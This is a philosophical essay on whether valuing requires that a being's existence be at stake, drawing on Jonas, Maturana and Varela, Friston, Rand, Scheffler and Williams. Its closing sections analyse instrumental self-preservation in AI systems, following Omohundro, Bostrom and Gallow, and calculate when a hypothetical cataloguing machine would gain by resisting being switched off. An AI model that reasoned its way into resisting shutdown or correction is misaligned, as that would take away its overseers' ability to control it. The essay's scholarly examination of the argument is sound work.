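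Some organisms can also stop and start again. Certain bacteria form spores when starved, and these can survive for years with almost no detectable metabolism and revive when conditions improve. A spore is rather like the robot under the sofa, so it isn't strictly true that an organism has to act at every moment to exist. A defender of Jonas can still say that the bacterium made the spore's protective coat, while the robot had no part in making its casing. The premise would then be that an organism exists because of what it does or has done, which is weaker than Jonas's claim.

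The activity of all four can fail, if "fail" just means "stop". The flame goes out, the hurricane breaks up over land, the robot's battery runs out and the bacterium dies. "Fail" can also mean "fall short of an aim". The robot fails in this sense when it doesn't reach its dock, but the aim is its owner's. A bacterium can fail in this sense on its own account only if it already has an aim, so on this reading the premise assumes the purpose that the argument is meant to establish.

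The phrase "better or worse for" is similarly ambiguous. When a weather forecaster says that cold water is bad for a hurricane, she means that it will weaken the hurricane. If "bad for" means only that something weakens or ends a thing, the argument applies to hurricanes as well as bacteria, and few people would conclude that hurricanes have values. If it means that something harms the being, we need a reason to think that ending a bacterium harms it and ending a hurricane does not.

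Survival also seems too narrow a standard for what is good for an organism. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. If staying alive were the only standard, spawning would be among the worst things a salmon could do. Jonas, too, thought mere survival was the wrong standard. In a passage Weber and Varela quote, he remarks that if permanence were the point, life should never have started, and that what matters is the "duration of what". Presumably what is good for a salmon is living as salmon do, which includes spawning. If so, we can't work out what is good for it just from its need to keep itself alive.

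### Self-production and regulation

In Santiago in the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of how an organism exists through its own activity. They defined a living system as autopoietic, or self-producing. As Weber and Varela state the definition, such a system is a network of processes that make components. Those components continually regenerate the network and set the system apart as a distinct unit.

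A single cell meets both conditions. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together so that they can react. The robot meets neither, because charging its battery does not produce a battery, a wheel or a casing. A flame's heat keeps it burning, but the flame doesn't make its own boundary.

The definition fits larger organisms less easily. Weber and Varela do not think that an animal is a self-producing unit in the same way that each of its cells is. They suggest that a many-celled organism inherits its independence, and its ability to find things meaningful, through its nervous system. It is hard to see how that would work for an oak, which has no nervous system.

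They argue that self-production gives even a single cell a point of view. The physical environment contains sucrose, but sucrose is food only for an organism that can metabolize it to stay alive. They distinguish this environment from the organism's "world", which is the environment as the organism evaluates it in terms of its own survival. On this view, an organism's contact with its world always involves value, because whatever affects the organism either helps or hinders its continued existence.

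The attraction of *E. coli* to fucose makes it harder to accept Weber and Varela's claim that outside stimuli become relevant to an organism only through their meaning for its self-maintenance. Fucose guides the cell but apparently doesn't help sustain it. Weber and Varela could reasonably reply that the cell has made a mistake, like a hungry person biting into a wax apple. That reply would even support the idea that the cell has a standard it can fall short of.

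One might also doubt that self-production implies purpose, since Maturana and Varela originally said it did not. Hverven and Netland (2021) point out in *Projection or encounter?* that Maturana and Varela's first theory was explicitly non-teleological, meaning that it did not appeal to purposes. Varela later interpreted the same organisation as purposive. He may have been right to change his mind, but the definition of self-production alone evidently didn't require him to.

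Ezequiel Di Paolo, who worked on the bacterial swimming study described earlier, found another problem in 2005. Self-production is all or nothing, so we can use the definition to distinguish living cells from dead ones, but not to say that one living cell is doing worse than another. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. A cell with 80 units and a cell with 12 are both still producing themselves, so they are equally autopoietic, even though the second is closer to death.

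Di Paolo's solution was to require *adaptivity*. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive and changes that take it further away, and it does so before it reaches a limit. If the cell with 12 units registered that its store was falling and began to search for food, the fall would make a difference to what the cell did, and not just to an observer measuring it.

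Di Paolo wanted to explain how things could be better or worse for a system itself, so it matters whether the system does anything about its situation. An observer can find differences of degree even between systems without adaptivity. A flame in a strong draught, for example, is closer to going out than a flame in a lantern, though neither can respond. But ranking the two flames by their chances doesn't show that anything is better or worse for the flames themselves. Hverven and Netland quote later work by Di Paolo and two colleagues, who leave open whether flames and tornadoes maintain themselves in the basic sense but find no sign that they regulate their interactions with their surroundings.

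The bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* meets this requirement more clearly than *E. coli* does. Its swimming seems to depend on its metabolism, whereas *E. coli* ordinarily responds to chemicals outside the cell and not to how well fed it is.

The robot seems to meet the requirement too, since it monitors its charge and heads for the dock before the battery is empty. But unlike the bacterium, which both regulates and produces itself, the robot has only a form of regulation, and the flame has only something like self-production.

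A cleaning robot that regulates its battery protects its ability to work, whereas a bacterium that regulates itself protects its own existence. The robot will still exist if it stops regulating its charge, but the bacterium will not if it stops regulating itself for long enough, which is what philosophers in Jonas's tradition mean by calling living things precarious. This explains the difference better than the answer Jonas would give, that the robot regulates its battery for our sake because we built it to clean floors. Natural selection built the bacterium's signalling system, and the bacterium had no more say in that than the robot had in its design.

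If the argument works, it applies to anything that must keep rebuilding itself to survive, whatever it is made of. A robot that would fall apart unless it kept rebuilding its own circuits and casing would have as much at stake as a bacterium does.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a more mathematical account of how things maintain themselves. His *free energy principle* starts from the observation that a living thing occupies only a small fraction of the states it could physically be in. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water, and it soon dies if it spends long on dry land.

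Each sensation therefore has a probability for a creature of that kind. The less probable the sensation, the greater its *surprise*, a technical term that does not imply that the creature feels surprised. If *p*(*o*) is the probability of a sensation *o*, its surprise is −ln *p*(*o*). Suppose a fish's gills are wet 999 times out of 1,000. Wet gills then have a surprise of −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, and dry gills have a surprise of −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. A fish that keeps its average surprise low will mostly stay in water.

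An organism usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because that would mean taking account of every possible cause of what it senses. Friston's answer is that it can reduce a related quantity, the free energy *F*:

F = −ln p(o) + D

Here *D* measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of its sensations is from the best guess it could make. Since *D* is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low. The organism can reduce free energy by improving its guess, which is how the principle explains perception, or by acting to change what it senses. For example, the fish can realise it is on a sandbank, and it can flap back into the water. According to the principle, we can describe anything that persists as if it were reducing its free energy, whether or not it calculates anything.

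This does not seem to explain how things become good or bad for a living being. It would count states typical of creatures that survive as good and surprising states as bad, but what is typical need not be good. For someone with a chronic illness, a day without pain may be very improbable, but it would still be a good day. A supporter can answer that the relevant probabilities are those for healthy members of the species, but to pick out the healthy members, we would already need to know what is good for them.

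In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that the free energy principle misses what is distinctive about living things. It describes systems that stay stable, and many lifeless things are better at that than organisms are. A living thing is inherently unstable. It has to keep remaking the structures that hold it together, and it changes in the process. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, for example, but once it becomes a butterfly it flies and drinks nectar, so we could not explain the animal's life as a constant return to one set of states.

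A defender of the principle could widen the description to include the typical course of a whole life, with each stage making the next one probable. That would account for the caterpillar, but it wouldn't answer Nave's more basic point, because we could also describe the typical course of a mountain's erosion in terms of probabilities. The mountain does nothing to bring about its erosion, and no part of the mountain depends on what it does.

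Supporters can also say that the principle was never meant to distinguish living things from lifeless ones, and that applying to both is no more a flaw in it than in the law of gravity. This is a good defence of the principle, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the principle explains why things matter to organisms. Spinoza's conatus has the same limitation, because if everything that lasts counts as striving to last, striving can't be what makes things good for a bacterium but not for a brick.

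### Whether we read purposes into organisms

The argument so far relies on words such as "search", "regulate" and "fail", which come from human life. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object that Jonas's philosophy is anthropomorphic. According to Hverven and Netland, Villalobos and Ward argue that natural science has shown that there are no purposes in non-human nature, and that Jonas finds them there only because he projects his own experience onto other organisms.

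Jonas relied on human experience. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he grounded the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, and not in scientific explanations. He imagined a divine mathematician who knew the position and movement of every particle and nothing else. This god would see matter flowing through an organism but would miss that the organism was alive. Jonas thought we can recognize life because we are alive ourselves.

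Hverven and Netland defend Jonas in five steps. They first address the claim that science has disproved natural purposes. Jonas answered that modern science excluded purposes from the start, as a rule of method, so it could not have discovered that they don't exist. Someone who surveys a forest only by measuring the heights of the trees won't record any birdsong, but that doesn't show the forest is silent. This is a good reply to the claim of disproof, but it gives no positive reason to believe in purposes, and it doesn't remove the suspicion that biology has done well enough without them.

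Hverven and Netland next argue that nobody can consistently deny that purposes exist, because someone who argues that there are none is trying to persuade people, which is a purpose. They accept that this establishes purposes only in human beings, and then appeal to evolution. Since we descend from other organisms, it would be odd if purposes had appeared all at once in us and nowhere else.

Evolution makes it hard to believe that purposes appeared suddenly with humans, but it doesn't show that the first cells had them. Birds descend from animals that couldn't fly at all, so a species can have an ability that its distant ancestors lacked entirely. Some of Jonas's critics think that aims and meanings arose with language. Hverven and Netland find this too abrupt, and apes and dogs do seem to want things without having words for them. But purposes could have begun somewhere between bacteria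 and apes, perhaps with the first nervous systems.

The fourth step is metabolism, which all organisms share. The philosopher Renaud Barbaras objected that we cannot infer an inner life from an outward process such as an exchange of chemicals. Hverven and Netland agree that chemistry alone would not justify the inference. They reply that Jonas started with meetings between living things, in which we recognise life directly, rather than starting with chemistry and adding an inner life to it.

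This recognition is Hverven and Netland's last step. They found good examples of it in Jonas's manuscript *Organism and Freedom*. Jonas wrote that if we are unsure whether a lizard by the roadside is alive, we can tickle it with a stalk of grass to see whether it moves, and that we can watch a sapling for some days to see if it grows. Hverven and Netland think that we see the lizard's movement as something the lizard does, before we form any theory about its insides.

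That is probably true of how we see lizards, but how we see them is less reliable as evidence of purpose. A robot with a touch sensor would also move when tickled, and a child might well think it was alive. Hverven and Netland allow for mistakes and say that a closer look usually corrects them. But a closer look at the robot would mean opening it and finding a motor, and meeting the lizard was supposed to come before that kind of outside knowledge. Encounters also help least with the organisms the argument most depends on, such as bacteria. We can't meet a bacterium face to face, and under a microscope a drifting speck of dust can look as lively as a cell.

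Hverven and Netland admit another weakness in Jonas's thinking, which is that he tended to understand an animal as a person minus some abilities and a plant as an animal minus some more. They object that an eagle's flight is not a lesser version of walking. This bears on the charge of anthropomorphism, because someone who looks for purposes only in creatures that seem similar to himself will overrate some and overlook others.

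The charge is strongest against the claim that a bacterium has an inner perspective or is concerned about its future. It is weaker against the more modest claim that sugar helps a bacterium survive and that the bacterium regulates itself accordingly. We can confirm the second claim by experiment, without imagining what it is like to be a bacterium. But it supports only the conclusion that some things are good for bacteria in roughly the way that water is good for an oak.

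### From good for a being to valued by it

The weakest of the four premises is that whatever is better or worse for an organism is a value for it. "A value for it" can mean something that benefits the organism or something the organism values. Fresh fruit was good for sailors with scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C, and it was good even for a sailor who didn't value it and threw it overboard.

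People also value things that are bad for them, at least by the standard of survival. A prisoner who goes on hunger strike to get better treatment for other prisoners values their welfare, even though the fast may kill her. So we can't work out what someone values from what keeps her alive, or the other way round.

Unlike the sailor, a bacterium does pursue what is good for it. But pursuing something isn't enough for valuing it, as the reluctant smoker shows, because valuing includes judging one's other wants. A bacterium caught between an attractant and a repellent may swim whichever way the stronger signal sends it. This settles the conflict between its two tendencies, but the cell does not side with one and regret the other, which the squash player who longs to hit his opponent can do even if he gives in.

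Spinoza defines desire as appetite of which we are conscious, which suggests that consciousness makes the difference. But a smoker can be fully conscious of his craving without endorsing it.

Weber and Varela would probably say that this sets the standard too high. They describe the bacterium's dealings with its world as a prototype of the richer kinds of value that came later. Something like this may well have happened. The ability to tell food from poison is very old, and creatures that care about prisoners presumably descend from creatures that could only do that. Heylighen traces a similar path through evolved stand-ins for survival, such as taste. But a prototype can lack what later develops from it. Writing seems to have developed partly from marks for counting goods, and those marks could not yet express what a poem does. If valuing grew out of self-maintenance, that would support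 the causal claim but not the constitutive one.

Jonas's followers could give up the claim that bacteria value things and defend only the weaker version of the constitutive claim, that having something at stake is necessary but not sufficient for valuing. The sailor and the bacterium are then no objection, because the weaker claim does not require either of them to value what is good for them. The hunger striker even seems to support it, because going without food shows how much she cares about the other prisoners only if she needs to eat.

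But her need for food may explain only how she shows her concern, not how she came to have it. She presumably cared about the other prisoners before she stopped eating, and she could have written letters on their behalf instead.

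## Whether a being that could not be destroyed could value anything

In "The Objectivist Ethics", the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand (1964) imagines an immortal robot that moves and acts but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. She argues that it "could have no interests and no goals" because it would have nothing to gain or lose. If she is right, only a being whose own existence is at stake can value anything, which is the weaker version of the constitutive claim.

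### Rand's argument

Like Jonas, Rand traces value to the fact that organisms must act to stay alive. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A value is "that which one acts to gain and/or keep".
2. An agent can act for a goal only if it faces an alternative, so that its action affects which outcome comes about.
3. The one fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing.
4. Only living things face that alternative, because matter lasts whatever it does, whereas an organism dies if it stops sustaining itself.
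5. Therefore only living things can have values.

Rand also concludes that each organism's life is its ultimate value, the end that all its other goals serve and the standard for judging them.

The argument has a gap before the fifth step. Even if the alternative of existing or not existing is fundamental, in the sense that a being that stops existing faces no more alternatives, it doesn't follow that a being that can't stop existing faces none. A judge who can't lose her post still has cases to decide. Rand uses the robot to fill this gap by making it seem obvious that a being that didn't face life or death would have nothing to act for.

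Even if Rand's example of an indestructible robot works, it may not support her conclusion that only living things have values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) objects that the example shows only that something that can't be harmed has no values, not that lifeless things have none. Because real robots can break down, the entry infers that they do have values. But this follows only if needing something in order to work is enough for having values, which would mean that a car engine values oil.

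### Changing one thing at a time

Rand's robot differs from us in three ways. It cannot die, nothing can change it, and nothing it does can fail, because no outcome is worse for it than another. To find out which difference rules out values, we can imagine beings that have only one of them.

Suppose a single hammer blow would shatter a robot, but nothing short of destruction could affect it. It would not notice the hammer coming, because noticing is a change. The philosopher Michael Huemer points out in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* that a robot that nothing could affect would be unaware of its surroundings and, by Rand's own theory, would not be conscious. So the fragile robot apparently values nothing, even though its existence is at stake. Theologians who believe that God never changes and yet loves the world would say that a changeless being can value things, but they would have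 even less reason to accept Rand's conclusion.

A mortal pianist who never played a wrong note could still love the sonata she was playing. She would know how it sounded with mistakes and prefer it without them. Huemer gives a similar example against the claim that values require an alternative. If you knew you would receive a million dollars tomorrow whatever you did, the money would still be good for you. Rand could answer that nobody acts to gain money that is coming anyway, so by her definition it isn't a value. But you could still be glad about the money, and being glad about something is part of valuing it.

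Huemer describes an immortal robot that loves several people, has a passion for classical music and holds strong moral convictions. He thinks this robot plainly has values, so Rand's example, with these details filled in, refutes her. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, imagines an indestructible robot with the full range of human emotions. It would be very sad if its house burned down, so it would have a reason not to set fire to the house, even though the flames couldn't hurt it. An immortal mother would have even more to lose if her children were mortal.

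Moen also describes the reverse case, a robot that must act to avoid destruction but feels nothing. He thinks it would only be "moving stuff around" and wouldn't care whether its actions continued. If both robots are possible, a risk of destruction is neither necessary nor sufficient for having values.

### Whether the robot's goals would be goals in name only

Robert Nozick criticised Rand's argument in his 1971 essay "On the Randian Argument". According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a hostile summary by a defender of Rand, Nozick asked whether somebody could program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it. He also asked why the immortal robot couldn't read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and act on the values it recommends.

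Harry Binswanger, an associate of Rand, replied in a 1977 letter, later published on the Ayn Rand Society's blog, Check Your Premises. He observed that the robot would be convinced by the argument that it can't have values, among others. His more serious reply was that we cannot distinguish an action's goal from its other effects without reference to life and death. If the robot leaves footprints while gathering stones into piles, why should we call the piles its goal and not the footprints? A beating heart both circulates blood and makes a sound, but circulating blood is its function partly because that keeps the animal alive. Nothing the robot does helps to keep it alive. A later post on Check Your Premises concludes that an end with no connection to the needs of life would be a goal "in name alone".

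Rand says that by calling an organism's automatic functions goal-directed, she means only that they result in preserving its life. Huemer objects that everything has results, so a raincloud could equally be said to have the goal of making the ground muddy. Binswanger avoids this objection by counting only results that benefit the agent's life as goals.

But we could also distinguish the piles from the footprints by knocking over a pile to see whether the robot rebuilds it, and sweeping away the footprints to see whether it walks back to replace them. If it always rebuilds the pile, goes round any wall in its way and ignores the missing footprints, its goal is to pile up stones. This test shows that we can identify an agent's goals without asking what keeps it alive. It doesn't prove that the robot values its piles, since a torpedo that corrects its course would pass a similar test.

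Binswanger also argued that the robot can't act for the sake of an outcome that makes no difference to it. "Makes no difference to it" could mean that the outcome leaves the robot's own condition unchanged, or that the robot doesn't care about the outcome. A woman in Oslo who pays for a well in Malawi may be no richer or healthier when the well is finished, but she can care a great deal whether it works. Because nothing can damage the robot, outcomes leave its condition unchanged, but Binswanger still has to show that it couldn't care about them.

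Some of Rand's defenders would say that the woman must benefit indirectly. Conjectures and Refutations gives a similar answer about admiring a good singer whose songs you don't like. Other people might enjoy the songs and become more productive, which would make you better off. That may be true, but people hardly ever admire singers for that reason.

A better reply is that an immortal being couldn't have the feelings that caring involves. Binswanger wrote that a robot feeling pleasure or pain would violate the conditions of the example, and that pleasure and pain depend on life. Moen considers the related idea that feelings exist to steer us towards what keeps us alive, and would be pointless in a being that could not die. He accepts that they would be pointless, and that a species that became indestructible might lose them through evolution, but he points out that pointless feelings can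 still exist.

Suppose a mother becomes immortal in her sleep and never finds out. In the morning she makes her children's breakfast and worries about the youngest one's cough. If only mortals can value things, she stopped valuing her children overnight, although nothing in her thoughts, feelings or behaviour has changed. This is very hard to believe. A defender of Rand could say that her love is left over from her mortal life, and that a being that had always been immortal would never have come to love anyone. That may be true, but it is a claim about how love begins, and it allows an immortal being to have values.

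### Whether life is the ultimate value

Moen agrees with Rand that life makes values possible, that organisms have to pursue values to stay alive, and that values exist only in relation to living agents. But he denies that any of this makes life the ultimate value. The third point of agreement fits awkwardly with his indestructible robot, unless the robot counts as alive.

Nathaniel Branden, another of Rand's associates, argues that we can't value anything unless we are alive, so anyone who values anything has already accepted life as the basic value. Moen replies that such a person need only value life to some extent. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the ultimate value, has to be alive to enjoy anything, so she can value life as a means to pleasure without treating it as the basic value.

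Nozick found a stranger consequence in the idea that life is valuable because we need it to have values. Nobody would value a cure for cancer if nobody got cancer, so by the same reasoning cancer would be valuable. Rand's defenders can avoid that conclusion by saying that only what is necessary for *every* value is itself a value. But if Rand is right that an indestructible robot could not value anything, mortality is necessary for every value, so being mortal would be a value. This is odd because her theory also holds that whatever threatens an organism's life is bad for it.

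Defenders also argue that consistently pursuing any ultimate end other than survival would lead to death. In his letter, Binswanger added that nobody has spare time to pursue ends unrelated to survival, because every such pursuit uses energy and resources. But somebody devoted to protecting a forest has good reason to eat well and look both ways when crossing the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* reports that the philosopher Eric Mack objected in 1984 that one could consistently treat survival as a means to a life of this kind. In any case, these arguments concern how mortals should live. No end would lead to an immortal being's death, and it would not need to spend any time or energy on survival.

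Moen himself thinks that happiness, not life, is ultimately worth having. He imagines a patient who can buy an anaesthetic for five dollars before an operation. She has an excellent reason to buy it, although it will not affect her survival or how well the operation turns out. He also imagines a condemned prisoner who must choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes to kill, and crucifixion, which takes two days. The prisoner should choose the injection, even though he would live longer if crucified.

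Moen still thinks life can be the right standard for choosing what to pursue. What makes us happy depends partly on what we already value, so supporters of rival candidates react differently to the same election result. If we chose our values by asking what pleases us, we would mostly confirm the values we already had. He suggests that Rand may have held this view, since she called happiness the purpose of ethics but not its standard.

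His examples show that a longer life is not always a better one, and that whether a life is worth living can depend on what it contains. (Bernard Williams similarly thought that our reasons to go on living come from what we want to do with our lives.) But the examples don't show that happiness is the only thing worth having for its own sake. A dying father, for example, may want his daughter to finish school, even though he won't be there to be happy about it.

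### Scheffler on limited time

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler makes a more modest claim than Rand's, arguing that valuing, as human beings know it, depends on having limited time. We understand our lives as a series of stages, from childhood to old age, each with its own tasks and satisfactions. We live with the possibility of illness, injury and danger, which would mean something quite different to people who could not die. And because our time is limited, we can't do everything and have to decide what is most worth doing.

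Having limited time is not the same as being at risk of death. Touchstone (2018), in *On Life and Value within Objectivist Ethics*, compares two beings that face the same rate of fatal accidents, *r*. One never ages, while the other will die after ten years if an accident doesn't kill it first. She calculates how many years each can expect to live as

E = Σ [1/(1 + r)]<sup>t</sup>, added up from t = 1 to t = T

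where *T* is the longest the being could live. If *r* is 10 per cent, the unageing being can expect 10 years and the other about 6.1. If they both become more careful and reduce *r* to 1 per cent, the unageing being can expect 100 years and the other about 9.5. Caution is therefore worth 90 extra years to one and little more than three to the other.

Rand's argument applies to both beings, since either could die at any time. Scheffler's applies more clearly to the one that is certain to die within ten years, because it has to fit its plans into a fixed period. Touchstone thinks that only a whole life can be an ultimate value, and that this difference therefore matters for Rand's theory too. The unageing being would need to stay alive to pursue anything else, but its life might never be complete.

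To refute Scheffler, we would have to find people with unlimited time who still loved some things more than others and chose between them much as we do. No such people exist, and the closest cases we have prove little. Small children love their parents before they know that anybody dies, but their time is still limited. Many religious people expect to live forever and still care about their gardens, but they expect to leave those gardens behind when they die.

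The immortal mother with mortal children would still need to choose, even with unlimited time. Her son will be six for only one year, and if his school play is on the same evening as an old friend's last concert, she can't go to both. Scheffler could reply that this urgency comes from the mortals around her. That seems true, but it means she doesn't have to be mortal herself to need priorities. His claim is more plausible for a world in which nobody dies and every missed opportunity recurs.

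### Risk to oneself and risk to what one cares about

In another of Scheffler's thought experiments, you know that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that many people would lose heart, and that a cancer researcher, for example, might see much less point in her work. This is a guess, but a believable one. If it is right, many of our values depend on other people surviving us, and a threat to those people can undermine our values without endangering us.

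An immortal mother crossing a busy road with her son is in no danger herself, but she has as much reason to hold his hand as a mortal mother does, because he could be hurt. The indifferent reasoner in the burning office, by contrast, could burn to death but had nothing to lose by its own standards.

Her son's death would be a loss to the immortal mother only because she already loves him. It wouldn't be a loss to a stranger who had never heard of him. The possibility of losing him may make her love more anxious, but it doesn't explain why she loves him.

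A person can value something that nobody can take away. A widower may treasure the forty years of his marriage, and nothing can now undo them. He might forget them, but he treasures the marriage itself, not his memory of it. He values it in the sense that he is glad things went as they did and would be sorry if they had gone otherwise.

Values therefore don't require mortality. Many values, such as a parent's protectiveness, make little sense unless something could go wrong, but it need not be the valuer's own death. To value something, an agent only has to care whether things are one way or another, and an indestructible being could do that.

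## Whether the wish to survive comes from values already held

An immortal mother could love her children without ever wishing to survive, because her survival would never be in doubt. A mortal mother who falls seriously ill usually wishes to survive, and if asked why, she may well mention her children. Rand and Heylighen derive values from survival, but she explains her wish to survive by something she already values.

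### Williams's categorical desires

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic account of such reasons in his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He noticed that we have many desires only on the assumption that we will be alive. A man buys a warm coat in September because he expects to be alive in January and doesn't want to be cold. If he dies in October he won't need the coat, so his wish to be warm gives him no reason to live until January. Suppose he also wants to finish a boat that he and his brother are building. Death would prevent that, so this desire gives him a reason to stay alive. Williams called desires like this one *categorical*, because they don't depend on the assumption that one will be alive.

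The difference matters most to someone who is wondering whether to go on living. Wanting to finish the boat can help him decide, but wanting a warm coat can't, because the coat matters only if he has already decided to live.

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who at 42 takes an elixir that stops her from ageing. Three hundred years later she is bored and indifferent to everything, and refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires. That is doubtful, since some people might never stop finding new things to care about. But one can doubt this and still accept that Elina lost her reason to live because she lost everything she wanted to live for.

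In a later essay Williams borrowed Spinoza's word for the striving to persist. He wrote that without a "conatus of desire, project and interest" it was unclear why he should go on at all. Spinoza treated particular desires as forms of this striving, but for Williams the desires come first and carry a person into the future.

A categorical desire doesn't always give someone a reason to survive, however. The dying father wants his daughter to finish school, but if her mother can pay the fees, she can finish without him. He has more reason to live if his wages pay the fees, or if he wants to be at the graduation. So a desire gives someone a reason to survive when his survival would help fulfil it or is part of what he wants.

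### Survival as a means to other ends

An agent could regard its survival as useful without having any human feelings about death. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including self-protection, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he restated the argument with a chess example. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off, because it plays no chess while it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, but that some members of his audiences objected angrily.

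*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. There is always another game to win, so the robot always has a reason to keep running.

Bostrom makes the same argument more cautiously. If an agent has a final goal that extends into the future, then in many situations it could make success more likely by acting later, provided it still exists. It therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Humans usually do, but Bostrom thinks a designer could build an artificial agent that does not.

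He also thinks "drive" is a misleading word, because it suggests an urge that an agent might feel and struggle to resist. Paying taxes on time helps people with almost any goal stay out of trouble, but nobody would say that people have a drive to pay taxes. Unlike a bacterium, Bostrom's agent has a goal beyond survival and works out that it must keep existing to pursue it. If it then acts to keep itself running, it has a drive to persist in the broad sense, but it derived that drive from a goal it already had.

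### When stopping is better

Imagine a machine whose only final goal is that somebody should catalogue a museum's beetle collection by the end of the year. If the machine continues, the chance of a finished catalogue is 0.9. If the museum switches it off, volunteers will take over, and the chance falls to 0.2. The value of continuing is

[P(goal | continue) − P(goal | stop)] × value of the goal

which is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7 of whatever the catalogue is worth to the machine. The result changes with what would happen in its absence:

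| What happens if the machine stops | Chance if it continues | Chance if it stops | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers take over | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| An equally good machine takes over | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A better machine takes over | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Nothing, because the catalogue is finished and safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the museum can run only one machine and a better one is available, the cataloguer should want the museum to replace it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a larger-scale example, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger can take control of the universe.

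A machine may still have a reason to continue after it finishes its task. Suppose the catalogue has a 0.99 chance of surviving without the machine and a 0.999 chance if the machine stays on to guard it. Staying on raises the chance by only 0.009, but a machine that cares about nothing else has no reason to give up even that. It would stop only if it also gave weight to a reason against continuing, such as the cost of its electricity or the wishes of the staff.

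The calculation also depends on what we compare survival with. The machine's survival makes the catalogue more likely if volunteers would otherwise do the work, and less likely if a better machine would. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related objection that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The paper considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and argues that neither supports his more alarming conclusions.

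People are harder to replace than the cataloguer because so many human desires include the person who has them. The man with the boat wants to finish it with his brother, and if he dies that can't happen, however good a shipwright takes his place. The sick mother may know that her sister would bring up the children well, which would ease one of her worries, but she also wants to be with them herself.

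### Gallow's objections

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports arguments and case studies that strongly suggest self-preservation is likely to emerge "no matter the initial goal". Taken literally, that is too strong, because the cataloguer has no reason to survive once its catalogue is finished and safe. The claim might still be true of most goals, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow set out to test this.

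In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow first separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to pursue it, because doing so would take too much time and would probably fail. The same can be true of survival. Suppose the cataloguer could resist being switched off, but the museum would abandon the project if the attempt failed. If the attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding, resisting gives a 0.9 × *q* chance of a finished catalogue, while giving in leaves the 0.2 chance with the volunteers. The cataloguer should resist only if *q* is greater than about 0.22. Below that, trying to continue would be a mistake, even though continuing would still raise the chance of a finished catalogue by 0.7.

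Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. We can easily imagine desires that would give her no reason to survive, such as a wish to die as soon as possible. To find out how common such cases are, he treats her desires as drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that she likes every outcome equally on average, that her liking for an outcome is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and that learning how much she likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

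On these assumptions, if Sia has to choose once between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. For each set of desires that favours the first act, there is an equally probable set that reverses every like and dislike while keeping its strength, and so favours the second. This holds even if one act would save her life and the other would end it.

With three or more acts, Gallow does find some biases. One favours acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to a single outcome for certain, its expected utility is just her liking for that outcome. If it might lead to either of two outcomes, she averages them, and a strong liking for one often cancels a strong dislike of the other. When her likings for outcomes follow the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of

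σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the chance that the act leads to outcome *W*. For a certain outcome this is σ, and for an even chance of two outcomes it is about 0.71σ. Acts with more certain results are therefore more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. This needn't favour survival. Gallow notes that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

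Another bias seems more promising for Bostrom's argument, because it favours choices that allow more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, and each day Sia can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is only a one-in-five chance that she wants the first, so she will probably wait. One might expect the same bias to make her protect her life, since she could make no more choices if she died.

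Gallow has a neat counterexample. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices than stopping does, so, other things being equal, a Sia who commits herself to a plan in advance is much more likely to play. (He also finds that she will often be inclined to preserve her present desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires this.)

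Bostrom's defenders can reply that nobody builds agents by drawing desires at random. Half of Gallow's randomly motivated agents would prefer death to life in a simple choice, partly because their desires can concern death itself. The cataloguer has no desires about death itself, but it wants to survive whenever that would help it catalogue beetles. Companies and museums generally build machines to do work, so we should expect many machines to have goals that take time and that they are well placed to achieve.

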